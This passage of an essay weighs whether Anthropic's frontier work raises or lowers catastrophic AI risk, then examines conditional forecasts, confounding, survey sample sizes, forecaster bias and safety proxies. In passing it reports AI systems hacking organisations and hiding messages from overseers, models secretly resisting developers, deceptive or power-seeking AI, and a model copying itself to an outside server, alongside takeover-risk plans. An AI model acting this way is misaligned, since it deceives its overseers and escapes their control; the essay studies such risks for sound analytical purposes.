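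The inputs also affect one another. A lab that spends more on research to improve its chance of leading usually speeds up its rivals too. If g is 10, raising q from 25% to 35% lowers the risk by one point, so the extra spending is worthwhile only if it adds less than one point to a.

Anthropic's recent success is a reason to raise q. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Anthropic is now winning the race, and Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks other companies will struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If q is 50%, the break-even value of a in the example rises to 5 points. But a leading company gives its rivals more reason to hurry than a struggling one does, so a is probably higher too. Even if Anthropic is ahead in 2026, it may not be ahead at the critical time. Karpf also thinks Amodei's warnings are a reason to stop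 entrusting him with so much power.

Anthropic could reduce risk more by influencing rivals than by leading. Suppose g starts at 10 points and rivals copy half of whatever makes Anthropic safer. The risk when a rival leads then falls by 5 points, so n becomes 5 and g shrinks to 5. With q at 25%, the total benefit is 0.25 × 5 + 5 = 6.25 points, compared with 2.5 if rivals copy nothing. The copying would remove 5 points even if Anthropic never led.

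Amodei's argument is therefore stronger than the plan people often attribute to him, which is to get there first, as long as rivals copy this much and wouldn't have adopted the same practices anyway. He and Mowshowitz disagree partly about how much of the copying depends on being ahead. If rivals would copy only half as much from a company in second place, the benefit there would be 2.5 points. Leading would then be worth an extra 3.75 points, and Anthropic should try to lead only if doing so adds less than that to a.

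### How much safer a careful company's lead would be

People can easily overestimate g. In an online argument about Anthropic, one commenter imagined an employee who puts p(doom) at 15% if Anthropic builds AGI and 30% if another company does. On those estimates, g seems to be 15 percentage points. Another commenter objected that other companies could still build AGI after Anthropic did.

Suppose there are only two companies, both eventually build AGI, and each system is as dangerous as it would be alone. The chance of surviving both is 0.85 × 0.70, or 59.5%, so the risk is 40.5% whichever company builds AGI first, and g is zero. If only the rival existed, the risk would be 30%. Anthropic's presence therefore adds 10.5 percentage points in this case, and we would have to include them in a.

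For g to be positive, the leader has to use its position to make what follows safer. The first commenter replied that the first company to reach AGI might strongly influence its early use and the rules people make for it. The company might also delay its own next system, or use its AI to defend against more dangerous ones.

AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates how much such efforts could matter. He describes five situations:

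- **Plan A:** Strong international cooperation gives researchers about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition.
- **Plan B:** The US government secures one to three years for the same purpose.
- **Plan C:** The leading company uses a lead of two to nine months to work on misalignment, then quickly hands further work to AI systems, even if the arrangement is rough.
- **Plan D:** A small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support from the rest of the organisation.
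- **Plan E:** Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, so the priority is to build political will.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. This 68-point difference is much larger than any plausible g, because Plan A requires governments to cooperate and a single company's lead can't bring that about. A careful leader is more likely to turn something like Plan D or E into Plan C. For example, suppose Plan C were 40 points safer than Plan E. If Anthropic had a 40% chance of achieving Plan C and a rival had a 20% chance, with Plan E as the alternative, g would be 8 points. Greenblatt recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, and emphasises that a company's leaders and staff are critical to both.

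Even 68 points might not be enough to offset a large acceleration. In Gan's model, adding a third lab raises the risk by 22 points if nobody else would have taken its place. With q at one third and n at zero, g would have to be 66 points for the new lab to offset that increase.

The AI Futures Project, whose example Gan used for calibration, also prefers international cooperation. According to Semafor, its *AI 2040: Plan A* calls on the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a Plan C would instead need a responsible company in the lead whose leaders will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Anthropic currently promises to delay mainly when it has a significant lead. In a close race it might therefore act much like its rivals, in which case g would be small even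 if Anthropic came first.

The essayist Scott Alexander is more optimistic. In an exchange quoted in Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander says that a really good version of Plan C has at least a 90% chance of working, which leaves at most a 10% chance of failure. His overall p(doom) is 25%. The gap is about 15 points, but it compares an excellent plan with an average of everything that might happen. If Anthropic had a 30% chance of carrying out the excellent plan and a rival had 10%, g would be roughly 3 points.

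Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, told Alexander that he found it extremely wild to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of 6–12 months. If Habryka is right, even a careful leader would have too little time to solve alignment, and g is close to zero. Mowshowitz thinks the approach might work in principle, but that the labs would very likely fail to carry it out, judging by how they work now.

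Marcus argues in *There are no heroes in commercial AI* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei isn't all that different from OpenAI's Sam Altman. He praises Amodei for opposing mass surveillance of Americans and military targeting without human involvement, but notes that the US military was using Claude to help choose targets. He also accuses both men of hype and of quietly postponing their predictions of AGI. These criticisms are a good reason not to infer a large g from Amodei's character, but they don't show that the two companies' models are equally dangerous, because safeguards and testing also depend on many other people.

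One forum commenter rated the labs directly, guessing that if an average lab has an influence of −100 for each dollar it spends, Anthropic's is −75. The commenter thought that a superintelligence controlled by Anthropic would be a bit less likely to kill everyone, but that the harm the company did by increasing competition outweighed this benefit. In the formula, this means g is positive and a is larger than qg. The commenter also saw a significant chance, though under 50%, that Anthropic is the worst lab of all because it makes people feel safe and so prevents good regulation.

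Another commenter already considered Anthropic more harmful than OpenAI because it gives people who worry about AI a financial reason to keep quiet and help it grow. But the commenter said the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude. We can't convert these ratings into percentage points, and neither commenter claimed they were more than rough opinions. But they show that someone can consider Anthropic the most careful lab and still think it raises the risk.

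### Why Carlsmith joined

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He wrote that the technology Anthropic was building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky, or to have less capable AI systems solve the problem quickly under enormous commercial and political pressure.

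Carlsmith did not think the medical or economic benefits of AI justified the danger. He thought the only viable reason for a company to develop superintelligence was that someone else might do it anyway. In a wiser and better coordinated world, he thought, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to continue. But he did not think Anthropic should shut down alone, because some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does. This part of his argument depends on replaceability, so it fails if closing Anthropic would substantially delay superintelligence or persuade others to stop.

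Carlsmith judged that Anthropic was good for the world in expectation, though he was less sure than he wanted to be. A frontier lab can do alignment research on the most capable models and publish it, show people examples of alarming model behaviour, and demonstrate good practice to the rest of the industry. It can also support regulation with credibility that outsiders lack. Most of these benefits fall under n. He was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing such things at a crippling cost to its business, so he seems to have put less weight on what the company would sacrifice once it was in the lead.

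As a test, he imagined the AI industry without Anthropic and felt worse about it. But he noticed that a proper comparison would require imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also noticed that Anthropic has attracted a large share of the people who work on AI safety, so a world without the company and its staff would look more dangerous than one where those people worked elsewhere.

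Carlsmith also argued that his decision didn't depend entirely on whether Anthropic was good for the world, because one person's work can lower the risk even at a company that raises it. Suppose Anthropic adds 10,000 microdooms and its 5,000 employees contribute equally to that harm. An extra employee would add about two microdooms by helping the company in general. If the same person's safety work removed 50, joining would lower the risk by about 48, but it would still be a mistake if they could remove more than that elsewhere.

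He acknowledged a strong objection to his new job helping to design Claude's character. Most of the danger may come from AI that disobeys its designers' instructions, in which case better instructions would do little good and his contribution would be much smaller.

Several replies were about money. One commenter thought that people who assess whether a model is safe shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if they conclude that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest but decided to accept Anthropic equity for the time being, to donate some of it and for his own security and freedom. If equity makes employees slower to recognise danger or act on it, Anthropic's lead is less valuable and g is smaller.

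Another commenter said that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's views, but that these views didn't appear to guide the company's lobbying. This is an objection to n, because employees' private beliefs don't change laws. Others asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith had written that such a time might come, and that he wished he were more confident the company would drop out then. Amodei has since written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out.

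Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, she says she called Carlsmith a sellout, and that nobody who is serious about safety can work at Anthropic. If she means that helping to build such a dangerous technology is always wrong, no estimate of a, q or g would change her mind. But respected people who join a lab may make the public trust it too much, which would reduce n. Carlsmith worried about this too, and published his criticisms of the company partly so that people wouldn't think he fully endorsed it by joining.

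### Whether it should stop now

Someone can think that founding Anthropic raised the risk without thinking that closing it would lower the risk, because much of the acceleration has already happened. Suppose that a is 4 points, of which 3 are due to what the company has already done, while qg is still 2.5 and n is zero. Then founding the company raised the risk by 1.5 points. Closing it now would prevent only the remaining point of risk from acceleration and give up 2.5 points of benefit, so closing it would raise the risk by another 1.5 points.

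In November 2026 Alexander argued against a position he called "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). It holds that companies that take alignment seriously should stop, their employees should quit and countries that take it seriously should restrict AI, even if everyone else keeps racing. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander would like a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks the world's best chance would be for careful companies to reach superintelligence first, which they couldn't do if they had stopped.

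Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts to speeding up because "we are the good guys". He thinks it has the same practical effect as openly nationalist plans to win the race, although Alexander's tone is much more careful. His objection is a good reason to distrust a lab's own estimate of g, since several labs can each believe they are the safest, as in Tan's model. Outsiders' estimates of g would be more convincing, particularly if they came from people with no money in the company and no friends there.

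Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that we should prepare for a global pause to fail, and considers this Alexander's best argument. But he thinks some people quitting and raising the alarm may improve the chances of a pause without doing much damage to the alternative. He also rejects the idea that a wrong act becomes acceptable because someone else would do it anyway, so for him the question is not only how much the risk changes.

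In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes an option between racing and closing. One lab would announce a halt to its capability research, defined in whatever way suits its own teams, and move the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If other labs didn't pause in response, it would resume training.

Such a lab would lose some of its lead but not all of it. If a temporary pause reduces q from 25% to 20% and g is 10 points, the lost lead raises the risk by 0.5 points. If the pause also has a 10% chance of starting a joint pause that lowers the risk by six points, the expected benefit is 0.6 points, so the attempt is slightly worthwhile even without any direct benefit from the lab's own delay. At a 5% chance, the expected benefit falls to 0.3 points, and the direct benefit would have to make up the other 0.2.

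Alexander and Irving therefore disagree partly about how likely other labs are to follow and how much of its lead a lab would lose by pausing briefly. Irving also disputes the assumption that a lab would be more willing to promise to pause if others did than to pause alone. To keep that promise, its leaders would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what rivals were doing and why, and he thinks companies tend not to act on such evidence.

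## Asking forecasters, and telling a shift from noise

Researchers ask people to estimate quantities that can't be looked up, such as how likely rivals are to follow a pause or how much risk a careful company's lead would remove. They often ask for conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event happens, because these connect p(doom) to things a lab might do.

### How conditional forecasts work

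Researchers choose a catastrophe U and a condition C, and define both precisely enough that a stranger could later tell whether they had happened. Each forecaster gives the probability of U, the probability of C, and the probability of U if C happens. These three answers determine the probability of U if C doesn't happen:

> P(U | not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)) / (1 − P(C))

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 10% for the catastrophe, 50% for the condition, and 12% for the catastrophe if the condition holds. The formula gives 8% for the catastrophe if the condition doesn't hold, so the forecaster thinks the risk is four percentage points higher when the condition holds.

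People find this difficult. Someone who answers 5%, 50% and 20% implies an impossible probability of −10%. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports that forecasters often gave contradictory answers like these at first. The survey checked for contradictions and asked people to revise.

A conditional prediction market produces the same kind of number through trading. As *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains, a trader might pay 12 cents for a contract that pays $1 if U happens, and get the 12 cents back if C doesn't happen. If the price settles at 12 cents, the traders collectively put the probability of U given C at about 12%.

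### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the largest regular source of such forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts (such as computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters, and members of the public. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Forecasters considered this risk under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and under rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

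The median expert gave these probabilities of such a catastrophe caused by AI:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15% by 2100. By the institute's calculation, the median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

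We could use these answers to estimate one lab's effect. Suppose a lab's decision to speed up raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 21%, with slow progress as the only alternative. If the whole eight-point difference by 2100 is due to speed, the decision adds 0.08 percentage points, or 800 microdooms, to the risk of this kind of catastrophe. The 20% and 21% are invented, and the institute claims only that its conditions partially identify the extra risk from rapid progress. Its summary also omits the number of respondents, which we would need to judge how precise the medians are.

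### Which events would change people's minds

The panel's conditions are broad, and a lab's action usually has a much narrower effect than making all AI progress rapid. McCaslin and colleagues looked for more specific events. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction (a population below 5,000) by 2100, and then for events that would change that probability a lot.

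The team turned the answers into 75 precise questions and chose the most promising by having eight superforecasters spend about a minute on each. The same eight then spent around 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, and 11 experts each answered three or six of them, chosen at random. The team later gave the superforecasters two more questions.

To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated what fraction of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction each answer would be expected to remove. With H as entropy, the standard mathematical measure of uncertainty, this is:

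> fraction removed = 1 − (P(C) × H(U | C) + P(not C) × H(U | not C)) / H(U)

The forecaster in the earlier example, who moves from 10% to either 12% or 8%, would lose only 0.7% of their uncertainty. An event scores well if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. The questions from the interviews that had a 2030 deadline were on average nine times as informative as popular questions on forecasting websites (p = 0.025).

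The superforecasters' average probability of extinction was 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%. The table gives the average chance of some of the events, and how many times higher each group's estimate of extinction would be if the event happened:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel or housing | 16% chance, 13 times | 37% chance, 1.9 times |
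| By 2030, a leading lab's AI proves to have been deceptive after a costly incident | 32% chance, 3.2 times | 66% chance, 1.1 times |
| By 2030, an AI arms race with no dominant country or company | 39% chance, 1.0 times | 38% chance, 1.1 times |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 38% chance, 2.4 times | 54% chance, 1.4 times |
| By 2070, high spending on AI, with alignment very difficult and little political attention to safety | 38% chance, 1.3 times | 19% chance, 4.2 times |

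Using the experts' averages, someone who puts extinction at 17% and applies a multiplier of 1.1 would estimate 18.7% with an arms race and 16.0% without one, a difference of 2.7 points. People who think a lab does harm mainly by intensifying competition might expect a larger difference, and this one is small compared with the effects in Gan's race model. But only four experts answered this question, and the forecasters may have expected intense competition whether or not it met the question's definition of an arms race.

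One person can dominate these averages. The first event would have multiplied the eight superforecasters' estimates by 13 on average, because one of them would have gone from 0.1% to 10%, a hundredfold rise. The other seven's estimates would not have changed on average.

The same people also gave quite different answers at different times. McCaslin and colleagues compared the one-minute answers with those from the longer survey two months later. For the 2030 questions, the scores for how informative each question was were almost uncorrelated between the two rounds (0.03). Every forecaster at first rated a question about whether AI revenue would double every two years as completely uninformative, but it ranked second in the longer survey. The scores for questions about 2050 and later were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.99, but the forecasters' probabilities for those events had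 a correlation of only 0.5.

The superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk also changed. In a follow-up in early 2024, their average was 0.94%, nearly four times the earlier figure. Two of the seven who took part had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five had not changed theirs. The researchers couldn't tell whether events or the exercise itself had changed the two people's minds.

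### How one person went from 3.38% to 17.42%

An itemised estimate makes it easier to see why someone's p(doom) changed. In 2025 a writer on an online forum published a p(doom) of 3.38%, and a year later raised it to 17.42%. Both estimates used AI safety commentator Liron Shapira's list of 11 reassuring claims, such as "AGI isn't coming soon". The writer estimated how likely each claim was to be true, multiplied the chances that they were false to get an "inside view", and then adjusted this for other people's opinions.

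| What the writer reconsidered | Events the writer cited | Effect on p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI progress will stall | Much better AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics and computer science | Up |
| Whether intelligent systems become moral | AI systems hacked other organisations and hid messages from their overseers, while admitting that such acts were wrong | Up |
| Whether people would notice a misaligned AGI and stop it | Labs and officials responded to incidents that did limited damage | Down (the chance of stopping it is now 30%) |
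| Whether insiders' silence is reassuring | Amodei's warnings, and a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 lab employees calling for a slower pace | Up |
| How far to defer to superforecasters | AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely | Up |

The inside view rose from about 37.5% to 42.22%. The writer then gave 60% of the weight to the median superforecaster, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%, and 40% to the inside view:

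> 0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

With the old inside view, this formula would have given 15.5%. Of the 14 points by which the estimate rose, only about 1.9 therefore came from changed opinions about the 11 claims. The rest came from changing how the writer took account of other people's opinions, as the writer acknowledges in the post.

The 60% weight is a judgement that the writer calls largely arbitrary. With the 80% weight that the superforecasters had in 2025, the answer would be 9.1%. The writer also mentions a logarithmic adjustment as an option, and averaging the logarithms of the odds with the same 60% weight would give 4.9%. Reporting the result as 17.42% therefore greatly overstates the method's precision. The calculation also mixes two outcomes, because the superforecasters' figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity, which is more likely than extinction.

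The itemised list is more useful than the total for assessing a lab. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face raised one factor, because it was evidence that capable AI can behave badly, and lowered another, because it led people to respond. In this writer's calculation, increasing the chance of stopping a misaligned AGI by ten percentage points lowers the inside-view estimate by about six points. To estimate the attack's effect, we could ask the writer what each factor would have been without it and recalculate. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 totals wouldn't show that effect, because too much else happened in between.

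People disagree about whether breaking an estimate into parts makes it more accurate. A research group that modelled nine kinds of AI-assisted cyberattack asked experts only about individual steps. The experts said narrower questions were easier to reason about, and the group thinks agreement is easier to reach that way, but it hasn't yet tested this against direct estimates of the total damage. A critic replied that if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model that connects the steps, and their agreement on the steps only hides where the uncertainty is.

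### Why the risk given a pause isn't the effect of pausing

If we treat a conditional forecast as a causal effect, we can get the direction of the effect wrong, even if the forecast is perfectly accurate. As an invented example, suppose that a danger sign, such as a model that secretly resists its developers, has a 20% chance of appearing. The lab pauses in 80% of the cases where the sign appears and in 10% of the cases where it doesn't. Pausing cuts the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 40% if the sign has appeared, and from 10% to 8% if it hasn't.

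| What happens | Chance | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Sign appears, lab pauses | 16% | 40% |
| Sign appears, lab continues | 4% | 50% |
| No sign, lab pauses | 8% | 8% |
| No sign, lab continues | 72% | 10% |

The lab pauses in 24% of cases overall, and the conditional probabilities are:

> P(catastrophe | pause) = (0.16 × 40% + 0.08 × 8%) / 0.24 ≈ 29%
>
> P(catastrophe | no pause) = (0.04 × 50% + 0.72 × 10%) / 0.76 ≈ 12%

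Pausing lowers the risk by 3.6 percentage points. If the lab always paused, the risk would be 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 8% = 14.4%, and if it never paused, the risk would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%. Someone who compared the conditional forecasts would wrongly conclude that pausing adds 17 points, because two thirds of pauses follow the danger sign, compared with about 5% of decisions to continue.

Statisticians call the danger sign a confounder because it influences both the action and the outcome. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* explains that conditional markets have this problem even if their prices are perfect. For example, readers of Dynomight's blog might be more charming than other people without the blog making them so. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, describes an imaginary election in which a society makes the wrong choice by following such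 markets.

The institute's panel seems to show the same effect. The median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The state of AI in 2030 can't cause losses in 2026, so experts must be treating the condition partly as information about what AI is already like. The eight-point difference in catastrophic risk may partly reflect such information too. McCaslin and colleagues say that the links in their trees don't have to be causal, and that they didn't ask experts whether the links were.

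Researchers can reword the question in two main ways. The first is to include the confounder in the condition. Forecasters compare pausing with continuing twice, once assuming the sign has appeared and once assuming it hasn't. Weighting the ten-point and two-point reductions by the chance of each case gives the correct 3.6 points. But this works only if the question includes everything that influences both the lab's decision and the risk, and outsiders rarely know what a lab has seen.

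The second is to specify a cause for the action that has nothing to do with the risk. "What is the risk if the lab pauses next year?" invites forecasters to imagine why it paused. A better question would be:

> "Suppose the lab tosses a coin tomorrow to decide whether to pause training for six months, and everything up to the toss is as it is now. What is the risk if the coin lands on pause, and what is it if the coin lands on continue?"

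Forecasters should still consider what follows the pause, such as how rivals respond, but they shouldn't infer from the pause that the lab has discovered something alarming.

A market could forecast the results of a decision made by a real coin toss. The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed making decisions with conditional markets, writes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that if an organisation always takes the option with the best forecast, forecasters don't always have a reason to tell the truth, because nobody tests what they said about the rejected options. Randomness also helps here, because if every option has some chance of being chosen, a suitable payment rule restores the incentive. For example, forecasts about an option with a 1% chance could pay 100 times as much if the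 organisation takes it. A lab would then sometimes have to act against its own best judgement. It might accept that for the date of a minor release, but is unlikely to when deciding whether to train a dangerous model.

### How many people it takes to detect a shift

Another approach is to ask people for their p(doom) before and after a lab acts. But answers change between surveys for many other reasons, including mood and rethinking the question.

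Suppose the same people answer twice, and that the changes in their answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 percentage points. The average change across n people then has a standard error of 10/√n. By the usual 5% standard, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true shift has to be 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.8 in total. Detecting an average shift of one point therefore requires:

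> n = (2.8 × 10 / 1)² = 784 people

The number needed grows with the square of the precision:

| People who answer both times | Smallest average shift they can reliably reveal |
|---|---|
| 8 | 9.9 points |
| 100 | 2.8 points |
| 784 | 1 point |
| 78,400 | 0.1 points |

The formula is a little too optimistic for a group as small as eight. Most of the shifts we calculated for single actions in earlier sections were well below a tenth of a point. We would need about 1.5 million people to detect a shift of 230 microdooms, the illustrative effect of Gemini 3 on the timing of GPT-5.2.

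If different people answer each time, the survey needs more respondents, because individuals differ widely in their answers. If answers within a survey have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a one-point shift takes about 6,300 people in each wave. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared its first and eighth waves using only people who had answered both, so new people joining the panel can't account for any change. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the share of these experts whose leading forecast was that AI would be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

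Publishing only the median can also hide a shift. If a tenth of a panel raise their estimates by ten points and the rest don't change theirs, the average rises by one point but the median may stay the same. A single extreme answer can distort the average, as the superforecasters' hundredfold multiplier showed, so it helps to publish both.

Even a panel of 784 people can show only that beliefs changed. Researchers could test whether news of the lab's action changed them by telling a random half of a panel about the action and comparing the two halves. With the same spread, each half would need 1,568 people. The comparison would still measure the effect of the news on opinion rather than the effect of the action on the risk.

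Asking forecasters directly about the difference may be more efficient. A forecaster who answers the coin question gives both probabilities at once, so changes of mood largely cancel out. If forecasters' estimates of the difference had a standard deviation of one percentage point instead of ten, a survey of 784 people could detect an average difference of 0.1 points. But forecasters who round to whole percentages can't express such small differences, and we don't know how stable forecasters' answers would be.

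### What a larger sample can't fix

Forecasting tournaments score forecasters by comparing their answers with what happened. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to do the scoring. A forecaster who gives extinction a 0% chance therefore gets a perfect score in every future where someone is alive to calculate it, while one who says 30% loses points in all of them.

Some researchers have tried to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome. In a self-resolving market, people earn money according to how well their answers agree with other participants' information. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that such markets reward honesty only if participants share a common prior, meaning they would all agree if they had the same evidence. People forecasting AI risk don't seem to share one. The superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' survey had already debated worried experts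 at length, in a project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, but their average forecast was still 0.25%, against 16.8% for the experts in the survey.

A good record on short-term questions is some evidence of skill, but most studies of forecasting accuracy cover forecasts of two years or less. In one major superforecasting project, the average question was open for 214 days. McCaslin and colleagues asked about events up to 2070 and extinction by 2100.

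Fair scoring requires strict definitions, but these can exclude an event very similar to the one people had in mind. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because the models were already public.

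Forecasts can differ much more because of their definitions than because of anything a lab does. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years. The median expert in the institute's panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at only 1%, even with rapid progress. The 272 experts' definition of a catastrophe required a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, while the institute's required about 800 million deaths. Assumptions about safeguards matter too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which describes the same study as the IDM piece, reports that only five of the risks stayed above 10% when the experts assumed that people would take pragmatic precautions.

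People can also misreport what a forecast was about. The institute once asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average expert's answer was 23%, and the institute's report treated this as the probability of rapid progress. A predicted share is different from a probability, since someone certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could also be certain that most will not. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out the error.

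Forecasts can also change what they predict. In the pause example, the risk was 18% if the lab never paused and 14.4% if it always did. Suppose the lab decides to pause if a respected panel puts the risk at 16% or more. Then no single forecast can be correct, because a forecast of 16% or more makes the lab pause, which lowers the risk to 14.4%, while a forecast below 16% leads it to continue, which leaves the risk at 18%.

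*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma and suggests using conditional forecasts to avoid it. The panel can publish "18% if the lab continues, 14.4% if it pauses", and both numbers remain correct whatever the lab decides. But the forecast still influences whether the lab pauses, and so which number anyone can test.

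### Forecasters who own shares in a lab

The people who know most about a lab's models often work there and own part of it. Carlsmith accepted this conflict of interest when he joined Anthropic. An Anthropic employee who replied to him wrote that he had hardly ever noticed his equity affecting what he argued for at work. He thought his friends, his status and his fear of saying something wrong influenced him much more. Another commenter answered that people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions, so failing to notice a bias is weak evidence of being unbiased.

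Unlike random variation, a bias that employees share doesn't shrink as more of them answer. If owning equity leads them all to understate the risk by two percentage points, the average estimate from 1,000 employees is still two points too low. A constant bias would cancel out when we compared two surveys, but this one may not be constant. If a rising share price increased it from two points to three, the average estimate would fall by a point even if the risk hadn't changed.

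The bias is hard to measure. We could compare employees who own shares with outsiders who don't, but people who think AI is safe are probably more willing to join a lab. Recording people's estimates before they join and again a year later would be better, though by then they would also have learned things outsiders don't know. Paying safety staff only in cash would remove some of the conflict of interest, but Carlsmith points out that an employee may still want to protect a salary, and that leaders have both the most equity and the most influence.

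People outside the labs can have a stake too. Researchers who have built careers on the danger from AI might find it hard to announce that the danger is small. McCaslin and colleagues found most of their experts through recommendations from their funders and their own contacts, and they warn that these experts don't represent the field. Of the 21 they interviewed, 13 put the probability of extinction above 10%. A panel that includes people from inside and outside the labs should publish the two groups' answers separately, along with any financial interests, because averaging the answers of two biased groups gives the right answer only if their errors happen to cancel.

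### Measuring things closer to the lab

Some effects of a lab's actions are observable within months, so researchers could track these instead of p(doom). Each is only a proxy, measured because it is related to the risk.

**A lab's lead over the others** is easy to estimate from test scores. In November 2026 the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within five points of each other on one index. But public scores leave out the models that labs keep for internal use. We also can't tell from them what the leader would do with its lead. A wide lead could give a careful company time for safety work or a careless one power that nobody can check.

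**Testing time** should fall if labs are cutting corners to keep up with rivals. To measure it, researchers would need to know the date a model was finished, which labs rarely publish. They would also need to know how much work the testers did, since two people testing for four weeks do less than ten people testing for two. Testers may also spend a long time on the wrong abilities and find nothing, and a lab can ignore the results of a good test.

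**Safety staffing** is a measure of effort, but the number of safety staff and their share of all staff can move in opposite directions. If a lab grows from 1,000 employees to 3,000 and its safety team grows from 100 to 200, the team has doubled but fallen from 10% of the staff to under 7%. Companies decide for themselves who counts as a safety researcher, and the figures leave out how many recruits came from other safety organisations.

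**Incidents** are closest to the harm, but we only know about those that someone notices and reports. Suppose a lab has ten serious incidents a year and detects 20% of them. If better safeguards then reduce the incidents to six and better monitoring raises the detection rate to 80%, the number of known incidents rises from two to about five, although the lab has become safer. A count also gives the same weight to a model deleting some files as to one copying itself to an outside server, and the worst possible incident won't appear in the data until it is too late to prevent it.

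Any of these measures becomes less reliable once a lab knows others are judging it by the number. The lab could delay a finished model's release by a month without testing it further, or classify engineers as safety staff. Outside evaluators with access to internal records could catch some of this.

An important advantage of proxies over p(doom) is that forecasters can find out whether they were right. Researchers could ask the coin question about testing time or incidents over the next year, and give more weight to people who predict these well. To estimate a shift in p(doom), they would still have to rely on untested judgement about how much each proxy affects the risk of catastrophe. As a partial check, McCaslin and colleagues propose waiting until their 2030 questions resolve, then asking the same forecasters for new estimates of extinction risk and seeing whether these have changed by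 as much as the forecasters predicted.
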